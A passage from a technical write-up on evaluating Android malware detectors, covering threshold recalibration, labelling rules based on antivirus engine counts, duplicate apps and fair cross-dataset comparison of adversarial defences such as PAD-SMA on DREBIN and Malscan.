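Recalibration is the remedy that takes the least work because it leaves the model unchanged. In the invented example, the developer would score 1,000 recent benign apps and raise τ from 0.40 to 0.50, which would bring the FPR back to 1% but lower the detection rate by one percentage point. *Whetstones* reports a more extreme case, in which thresholds set on a physical computer gave an FPR of 92% on virtual machines. New thresholds for each machine reduced it to 12%. The final procedure collects only 20 minutes of normal activity on a new machine, though the author had also improved the model by then.

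Collecting recent benign apps is harder, because someone has to confirm that they are benign. Amalapuram and colleagues note that VirusTotal's labels can take weeks or months to settle, so the newest files, which are the most useful for recalibration, have the least reliable labels. Suppose a threshold is set to flag ten of 1,000 supposedly benign apps, for an FPR of 1%, but five of those ten are mislabelled malware. The threshold then flags only five of the 995 benign apps, so the true FPR is about 0.5%, and the detector would miss malware that a correct 1% threshold would catch.

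Recalibration also can't correct a poor ranking. An early version of the *Whetstones* detector had an FPR of 3.75%. Moving the threshold alone to reach 1% would have put it slightly above the attack's typical score. Increasing the training data from 87,000 to 436,000 events instead brought the FPR down to 1.00% without narrowing the gap between the attack's score and the threshold.

Another approach is to withhold a verdict on unfamiliar files. Amalapuram and colleagues describe TRANSCENDENT, which estimates how well the training data support each verdict and rejects files with weak support. This avoids some confident mistakes, but each rejected file needs further analysis. They put an analyst's capacity at about 80 files a day. If a service checks 10,000 benign apps a day and rejects 5% of them, it needs about six analysts for those apps alone. If drift raises the rejection rate to 15%,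 the service needs about 19.

Most unfamiliar files may also be harmless. When Amalapuram and colleagues had SEED select the files farthest from its known examples for labelling, most were benign, which they attributed partly to benign files being more common. Analysts using a distance-based rejection rule could therefore spend much of their time on new but benign apps. The rule may also do little against attackers, since malware altered to resemble familiar benign apps may not be far from the known examples.

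Retraining is the only one of these remedies that can teach the detector about new malware, and it costs the most. Li, Akil and Bertino point out that labelling new malware takes either expert reverse engineering or slow sandbox runs. SEED's experiments give some idea of what the labels buy. They use a measure from TESSERACT called area under time (AUT), which averages a performance score f over N successive periods:

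AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f is the area under the precision–recall curve for malware. The next table shows AUT over the last 24 months of the AndroZoo data, averaged over three runs. HCL had labels for all its training apps from the first year, while SEED and the reduced version of HCL had labels for only 20%.

| New files labelled per month | Analyst time at 80 files a day | SEED | HCL, all first-year labels | HCL, 20% of first-year labels |
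|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days | 0.839 | 0.807 | 0.536 |
| 150 | 1.9 days | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.821 |
| 250 | 3.1 days | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.847 |

Going from 50 to 250 labels a month raises SEED's AUT by about four points and HCL's by ten. HCL has the higher AUT at 150 and 250 labels, but labelling its initial data by hand, about 33,000 apps from the first year, would take more than 400 working days. Labelling errors can also lower AUT. With only 5% of the early data labelled, SEED's AUT on AndroZoo was about 0.83 when Amalapuram and colleagues deliberately reversed 10% of the labels, and about 0.56 when they reversed 40%. Retraining later with correct labels restored it.

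None of these AUT figures involves a threshold, so they cannot show whether the FPR stayed at the operator's target. Each retrained model needs a new threshold, set on benign files it was not trained on. Without this step, the service could get worse even if the model improves.

A small labelled sample each month can help an operator choose between recalibrating and retraining. If the FPR at the current τ has changed but the detection rate at a fixed FPR has not, a new threshold is enough. If the detection rate at a fixed FPR has fallen, the detector is ranking files less accurately, which only a better model can fix.

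### Reporting both rates

If a results table gives only the nominal FPR, two detectors can appear to have the same false-positive rate when their actual rates differ. This would happen with MaMaDroid and APIGraph in ADD's time-aware test.

The achieved FPR alone doesn't show how the threshold was chosen. If a researcher reports a detection rate of 95% at an achieved FPR of 1%, the threshold might have been set on last year's files, or the researcher might have adjusted it on the test files until the FPR reached 1%. Only the threshold set on earlier files tests what an operator would have experienced. Readers can tell which method was used if the report also gives the nominal FPR, the value of τ and the dates of the calibration files.

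For the invented detector, a useful table would have two rows for the later year:

| How τ was chosen | τ | Nominal FPR | Achieved FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On last year's benign apps | 0.40 | 1% | 4.0% (40 of 1,000) | 96% |
| On the later test apps, for comparison only | 0.50 | 1% | 1.0% (10 of 1,000) | 95% |

The row for last year's threshold gives the false alarms the operator would have had to handle. The comparison row shows that the detector still ranks files well, so a new threshold would fix most of the problem. For a defence against adversarial malware, both rows should also give the detection rate on attacked malware. If the attacker can adapt to the threshold, the attack should be rerun at each τ.

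## Comparing results on DREBIN and AndroZoo

Researchers build their own datasets from DREBIN and AndroZoo, so two papers that each report a 95% detection rate on DREBIN at a 1% FPR may have tested quite different apps. The labels, features and share of malware also vary from paper to paper, and any of these differences can change the detection rate or the FPR at a given threshold.

### What the two names stand for

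The original DREBIN dataset has 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps from August 2010 to October 2012. It supplies only extracted features for the benign apps, so computing different features requires benign apps from elsewhere. For the PAD experiments, Li and colleagues took benign apps from AndroZoo, rescanned them and kept 42,333. It is unclear how many of these were in the original dataset. Rashid and Such used only 5,560 of DREBIN's benign apps, to match the number of malicious ones. In *Detecting Android Malware*, Chaieb, Ghorab and Saied (2024) drew 8,911 benign apps at random and had 8,828 left after processing. Arp's dissertation also gives separate ROC curves for two versions of DREBIN.

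The name AndroZoo identifies a dataset much less precisely than DREBIN does, because the AndroZoo collection keeps growing. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, put it at 13.0 million apps. Chaieb and colleagues found 22.0 million, and AndroZoo now lists 27.4 million. For each app, it gives the number of antivirus engines on VirusTotal that flagged the file, and researchers choose how many must flag an app before they label it malware.

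| Dataset and paper | Malicious | Benign | Malware share | Years | Engines needed for a malware label | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, original paper | 5,560 | 123,453 | 4% | 2010–2012 | 2 from a selected group | about 545,000 |
| DREBIN, Li and colleagues | 5,560 | 42,333 | 12% | before 2013 | as in the original | 10,000 |
| DREBIN, Rashid and Such | 5,560 | 5,560 | 50% | 2010–2012 | as in the original | 58,975 |
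| DREBIN, Chaieb and colleagues | 5,538 | 8,828 | 39% | 2010–2012 | as in the original | permissions only |
| AndroZoo, He and colleagues | 15,778 | 135,859 | 10% | 2016–2018 | probably 4 | 10,000 in their version of DREBIN |
| AndroZoo, Rashid and Such | 15,778 | 15,778 | 50% | 2017–2018 | 4 | 10,000 |
| AndroZoo, Molina-Coronado and colleagues | 9,600 | 9,600 | 50% | 2012–2019 | 7 | depends on the detector |
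| Malscan, Li and colleagues | 11,583 | 11,613 | 50% | 2011–2018 | 5 | 10,000 |

Rashid and Such started from a sample of 135,859 benign and 15,778 malicious apps. He et al. report the same counts, so this is almost certainly the same sample, but the two papers date it differently. He et al.'s range of 2016 to 2018 is more likely to be right, because they sorted the apps by date and trained on those from 2016 and 2017, while Rashid and Such split theirs at random and did not need the dates.

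In Li and colleagues' table of how many rewritten apps still run, the row headed "Androzoo" refers to the Malscan dataset, not a third dataset. The text beside the table gives the same count, 86 installable apps out of 100, for Malscan.

The choice of features also affects what an attacker can do. Li and colleagues left out features that an attacker can easily rename or hide, such as the names of an app's services and the network addresses in its code. Rashid and Such kept both kinds and let the attacker add or remove them. The two papers therefore measure attacks on different detectors, even though they start from the same 5,560 malicious apps. A limit of 50 changed features is hard to compare when one detector uses 10,000 features and another uses 58,975.

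### Which apps count as malware

Antivirus engines often disagree about whether an app is malicious. Many researchers call an app benign if no engine flags it and malicious if at least four, five or seven do, then leave out the apps in between. Including these apps, sometimes called greyware, can change a result considerably even if the detector and τ stay the same.

Molina-Coronado and colleagues trained a version of the DREBIN detector without any disputed apps. It flagged 4.3% of the apps that no engine had flagged, 30.4% of those flagged by one engine, 54.0% of those flagged by two, and 95.3% of those flagged by at least seven.

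Chaieb and colleagues give counts for AndroZoo. For every 1,000 apps that no engine flags, one or two engines flag about 190, and seven or more flag roughly another 190. At its given rates, the detector would flag 43 of the apps that no engine flags, 70 of those flagged by one or two engines, and 181 of those flagged by seven or more. The table shows three ways of treating the apps flagged by one or two engines. For simplicity, it leaves out apps flagged by three to six.

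| Apps flagged by one or two engines | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 181/190 = 95.3% | 43/1,000 = 4.3% |
| Counted as malware | 251/380 = 66.1% | 43/1,000 = 4.3% |
| Counted as benign | 181/190 = 95.3% | 113/1,190 = 9.5% |

The effect is similar across a threshold sweep if the disputed apps tend to score between the two clear groups. Counting them as malware lowers the detection curve, and counting them as benign raises the false-positive curve. Leaving them out gives the best-looking ROC curve, but a deployed scanner will still have to classify them. In the part of AndroZoo that Chaieb and colleagues counted, a rule that labels apps benign if no engines flag them and malware if at least eight do would discard 1.3 million of 6.0 million apps, nearly twice as many as it would label malware.

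The rule probably affects results under attack as well. Malware that many engines recognise tends to start with a high score, so an attacker has to lower the score further to evade detection. Excluding doubtful malware from the test set may make a defence look more robust for this reason alone.

The labels also change what the detector learns. Molina-Coronado and colleagues retrained the DREBIN detector with different labelling rules, using equal numbers of malicious and benign apps from 2012 to 2015.

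| Engines needed for a malware label | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 91.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 93.5% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 92.3% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 95.3% | 4.3% |

Detection mostly rises and the FPR mostly falls as the rule requires more engines to flag an app as malware. This is probably because malware flagged by only one engine looks much like benign software, so a model that learns to flag it also flags more benign apps. On these figures, moving from a four-engine rule to a seven-engine rule could cut the FPR by two-thirds without improving the detector.

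No number of antivirus engines is clearly the correct threshold for labelling an app as malware. Chaieb and colleagues ran apps from AndroZoo in an emulator and inspected them by hand. Their checks agreed with the malware label for only 60 to 65% of the apps flagged by one engine and about 80% of those flagged by five. Agreement levelled off from eight engines upwards. A high count can still be misleading, since 48 engines flagged a harmless app that contains malware signatures for testing antivirus software.

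They then trained their own detector on AndroZoo apps under several labelling rules and tested it on apps from DREBIN and MalDozer, another malware collection. When only apps with no flags counted as benign, accuracy was 89.2% if one engine's flag was enough for a malware label, and 92.5%, 92.9% and 92.5% if the rule required six, eight and ten. They recommend eight, but the last three results are too close to single it out. DREBIN's own labels also come from antivirus engines, so this part of the test is partly circular.

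Labels change over time too. Molina-Coronado and colleagues rescanned their 28,800 apps and applied the same rule again.

| First label | Benign after rescan | Disputed after rescan | Malware after rescan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (no engines) | 8,563 | 954 | 83 |
| Disputed (1 to 6) | 2,613 | 4,284 | 2,703 |
| Malware (7 or more) | 17 | 663 | 8,920 |

Only 100 apps switched between benign and malware. The disputed group changed much more, with over half its apps getting a clear label. Discarding disputed apps after the rescan would leave 11,193 benign apps instead of 9,600, and only 8,563 would be in both sets.

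Even the 83 apps relabelled from benign to malware matter at a low FPR. A detector with an FPR of 1% on the original 9,600 benign apps raises 96 false alarms. If these included all 83 relabelled apps, most of the alarms would be correct by the newer labels. Comparing an FPR of 0.5% with one of 1% makes little sense if nearly 1% of the benign labels may be wrong.

### Copies of the same app

Malware writers often repackage one malicious program many times, so a dataset can contain hundreds of near-identical files. Molina-Coronado and colleagues report that none of the papers that introduced DREBIN, AndroZoo and three other popular datasets gives the number of redundant apps. In their AndroZoo sample, they treated two apps as copies if both called the same Android functions the same number of times. Removing copies left 2,588 of the 4,800 malicious apps and 4,291 of the 4,800 benign apps.

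They then tested the DREBIN detector with and without the copies:

| Training apps | Test apps | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| With copies | With copies | 95.3% | 4.3% |
| Without copies | With copies | 93.3% | 3.1% |
| Without copies | Without copies | 92.5% | 5.6% |

Removing the copies from the training set lowered both the detection rate and the FPR, much as a stricter threshold would. Removing them from the test set as well raised the FPR from 3.1% to 5.6%, probably because the detector had classified most of the benign copies correctly. The FPR also rose for four of the other detectors that had started below 10%, so the increase is not specific to DREBIN's features.

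Copies can distort a curve. If a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set, the detector is tested partly on apps it was trained on. Copies with identical feature vectors also get the same score, so they cross the threshold together. If 400 of the 1,000 malicious files in a test are such copies of one app, raising τ just past that app's score lowers the detection rate by 40 percentage points, although the detector misses only one more distinct app.

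The same 400 files can dominate an attack result. A feature-space attack that works on one copy should work on all 400, so the test contains at most 601 separate trials instead of 1,000.

Copies are sometimes worth keeping, since a program that reaches users in 400 packages does more harm than one that reaches them in a single package. An operator may therefore want the detection rate over all files. A researcher testing how well a defence handles unfamiliar malware needs the rate over distinct apps, and has to remove copies before splitting the data into training and test sets. IEEE DataPort's *Dada*, a project on bias in Android datasets, publishes lists of file hashes for DREBIN and several other datasets so that other researchers can use exactly the same apps.

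### Equal settings, unequal strictness

Even with clean labels and no copies, a threshold set on one dataset may be far too loose or too strict on another. Stateful Detection, which raises an alarm when a query is too close to earlier ones, is an example. Rashid and Such calculated each training file's average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours and set the threshold at the 0.1 percentile of those averages, so about one training file in 1,000 lay below it.

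This rule gave thresholds of 94.6 on AndroZoo, 34.4 on DREBIN and 44.4 on the Windows data. The AndroZoo and DREBIN thresholds cut off the same share of training files, although the first is nearly three times the second. A query with an average distance of 60 would raise an alarm on AndroZoo but pass on DREBIN. If an operator used the AndroZoo threshold on DREBIN, the defence would also flag every query with a distance between 34.4 and 94.6.

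Using the same percentile doesn't guarantee the same FPR either. Stateful Detection's FPR was high on both Android datasets, even though the rule cut off only 0.1% of the training files.

Rashid and Such also tested a simpler defence that raises an alarm when two queries differ in fewer than ten features. They kept this limit, τ, at ten on all three datasets, although the number of features ranged from 10,000 to 58,975. How often two honest queries come that close depends on how many features a typical app has and how much the apps resemble one another.

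MalProtect rescales its distances. One of its threat indicators is

score = (average distance in the training data − distance to the nearest earlier query) / average distance in the training data

If the nearest earlier query differs in ten features, the score is 0.90 on a dataset with an average distance of 100 and 0.75 on one with an average of 40. Rescaling makes the scores easier to compare, but a score of 0.8 can still be rare among honest queries on one dataset and common on another.

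When scores lie between 0 and 1, it is easy to miss that the same threshold can give different false-positive rates (FPRs) on different datasets. The plain network in the PAD experiments chooses the more probable class, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Its FPR was 0.45% on DREBIN and 2.73% on Malscan. The FPR of PAD-SMA's malware classifier was 2.36% on DREBIN and 8.58% on Malscan.

Part of this difference may come from the mix of training files, since malware made up 12% of DREBIN and half of Malscan. In a separate experiment, Molina-Coronado and colleagues cut the malware in their training data to about a tenth of the number of benign apps. The DREBIN detector's FPR fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, and its detection rate from 95.3% to 74.0%. MaMaDroid's FPR fell from 8.5% to 0.8%, and its detection rate from 93.0% to 51.3%.

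Both detectors' results changed as they would under a stricter threshold, though the detectors were also trained on far less malware. Resetting τ on each dataset would remove the part of the difference due to the threshold and leave any difference in how well each detector ranks the files.

### A procedure for two datasets

Researchers comparing a defence across datasets should set the same false-positive limit on each one, then measure how much the defence improves on an undefended detector.

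1. Fix the apps and labels for each dataset. Publish the hashes, dates, engine counts and features, and remove copies before splitting the files. Use a time-aware split if the dates allow it.
2. Train the undefended and defended detectors on the same files, with the same features.
3. On each dataset, set τ for each detector on calibration files, aiming for the same FPR, such as 1%. Apply the target to the final verdict, and treat rejected benign and malicious files alike.
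4. Measure the achieved FPR on the test files. If the detectors miss the target by different amounts, add a comparison at equal achieved FPR and label it as such.
5. Attack both detectors with the same limits on changes and queries, adapting the attack to each detector and its threshold.
6. Subtract the undefended detection rate from the defended one, separately for clean and attacked malware, and give intervals for both rates and for the difference.

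Comparing a defence with the undefended detector on the same dataset helps show how much of its detection rate is due to the defence and how much to an easy dataset. Suppose a defence detects 90% of attacked malware on one dataset and 70% on another, while the undefended detector detects 80% and 20%. The defence adds 10 percentage points on the first dataset and 50 on the second, even though its detection rate is higher on the first.

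A separate curve for each dataset is best, because averaging the rates at each τ mixes strict settings with loose ones. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 gives an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 80% on one dataset, and an FPR of 9% and a detection rate of 96% on the other. The average is a detection rate of 88% at an FPR of 5%. If the detector catches 92% of malware on the first dataset and 94% on the second at an FPR of 5%, the averaged point lies below both curves.

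Averaging detection rates at the same FPR avoids this error and would give 93% here, but still weights the datasets arbitrarily. An operator whose apps resemble only one of the datasets should use that dataset's curve.

### Trying it on PAD's tables

The PAD paper by Li and colleagues suits this procedure because it tests the same kinds of network and the same attacks on DREBIN and Malscan. Li and colleagues describe 11,583 malicious apps in Malscan and use a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would give about 2,317 malicious test apps, but they report 3,100. Their miss rate of 0.42% fits 13 misses in 3,100, while no whole number of misses in 2,317 rounds to 0.42%. The test set therefore seems to contain 3,100 malicious apps, and the published accuracies imply about 3,042 benign ones. Because of this discrepancy, the size of the full dataset is uncertain.

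With these counts, and about 8,480 benign test apps for DREBIN, one can put 95% intervals on the false-positive rates.

| Detector | FPR on DREBIN | FPR on Malscan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 38/8,480 = 0.45% (0.3 to 0.6%) | 83/3,042 = 2.73% (2.2 to 3.4%) |
| PAD-SMA's malware classifier | 200/8,480 = 2.36% (2.0 to 2.7%) | 261/3,042 = 8.58% (7.6 to 9.6%) |

The intervals for the two datasets do not overlap in either row, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. PAD-SMA's classifier raises about five times as many false alarms as the plain network on DREBIN and three times as many on Malscan. The false-positive rate rises by 1.9 percentage points on DREBIN and 5.9 on Malscan, or about 190 and 590 extra false alarms for every 10,000 benign apps. The increase in percentage points is more useful to an operator than the ratio because it gives the number of extra false alarms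 to expect.

Recalibrating the detectors requires the scores of individual files, or at least a full ROC curve, and the published tables contain neither. The single points they report are not enough to rank the detectors on clean malware. On DREBIN, the plain network detects 96.36% at an FPR of 0.45%, and PAD-SMA's classifier detects 97.55% at 2.36%, so either could have the higher detection rate at an FPR of 1%.

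The false-positive rates above also leave out the benign apps that PAD's secondary detector rejects, and Li and colleagues do not publish an FPR for the combined system. At the 5% setting, we can estimate that rate from their accuracy and F1 on the remaining test files if we assume the secondary detector also rejected 5% of all test files.

On Malscan, about 5,835 of the 6,142 test files would remain. An accuracy of 95.72% means about 250 errors, and an F1 of 95.83% then implies about 2,870 true positives, which leaves about 2,715 true negatives. The malware classifier had 2,781 true negatives before any rejections, so the secondary detector must have rejected about 65 of them. Adding these to the 261 false alarms gives an FPR of about 10.7%. The same calculation for DREBIN gives about 73 rejected benign apps and an FPR of about 3.2%.

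These estimates depend on the assumed rejection rate. If the secondary detector rejected 6% of the test files, they would be about 11.7% on Malscan and 4.2% on DREBIN. But in their 2025 retest, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi counted rejected benign files as alarms and measured 10.43% on Malscan with retrained models, close to the first estimate. A rejection setting of 5% therefore seems to produce about three times as many alarms per benign app on Malscan as on DREBIN.

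The plain network's FPR is much lower than PAD-SMA's on both datasets, so PAD-SMA's gain over it under attack is not a comparison at matched FPR. AT-MaxMA, the adversarially trained network without a secondary detector, is a closer match. Its FPR is 3.11% on DREBIN, almost the same as the estimate for PAD-SMA, and 8.84% on Malscan, about two points lower than PAD-SMA's. The next table gives detection rates under two adaptive attacks. iMaxMA runs MaxMA five times in a row, and Mimicry has 30 benign apps to copy from.

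| Attack and dataset | Plain network | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMaxMA, DREBIN | 0% | 69.64% | 88.73% |
| iMaxMA, Malscan | 0% | 47.07% | 83.45% |
| Mimicry, DREBIN | 10.00% | 70.64% | 74.27% |
| Mimicry, Malscan | 7.00% | 52.48% | 53.68% |

Against iMaxMA, PAD-SMA leads AT-MaxMA by 19 points on DREBIN and 36 on Malscan. The DREBIN lead is easier to interpret because the two defences have very similar false-positive rates there. On Malscan, PAD-SMA's higher false-positive rate may account for some of its lead. The gain also applies only to this attack. In the later retest on Malscan, AT-MaxMA did better than PAD-SMA when the attacker could change up to 50 features.

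Against Mimicry, the leads are 3.6 points on DREBIN and 1.2 on Malscan. Both detectors were tested on the same apps, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise than treating the samples as separate, but it needs counts that Li and colleagues do not report. Treating them as separate gives 95% intervals for the differences of about −0.1 to 7.4 points on DREBIN and −1.3 to 3.7 on Malscan, both of which include zero.

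Under iMaxMA, PAD-SMA detects less malware on Malscan than on DREBIN, even though its false-positive rate is far higher on Malscan. A stricter threshold on Malscan would bring that rate down to DREBIN's level but could not raise the detection rate. At equal false-positive rates, the five-point gap in detection would therefore remain or widen.

The reason for the gap is still unclear, because Malscan differs from DREBIN in its years, labels and share of malware. One could test the effect of the malware share by retraining PAD-SMA on Malscan with that share cut to 12%, setting the thresholds again and rerunning the attacks. If the gap remained, the next step would be to apply the same labelling rule to both datasets, which requires the engine counts for every app.
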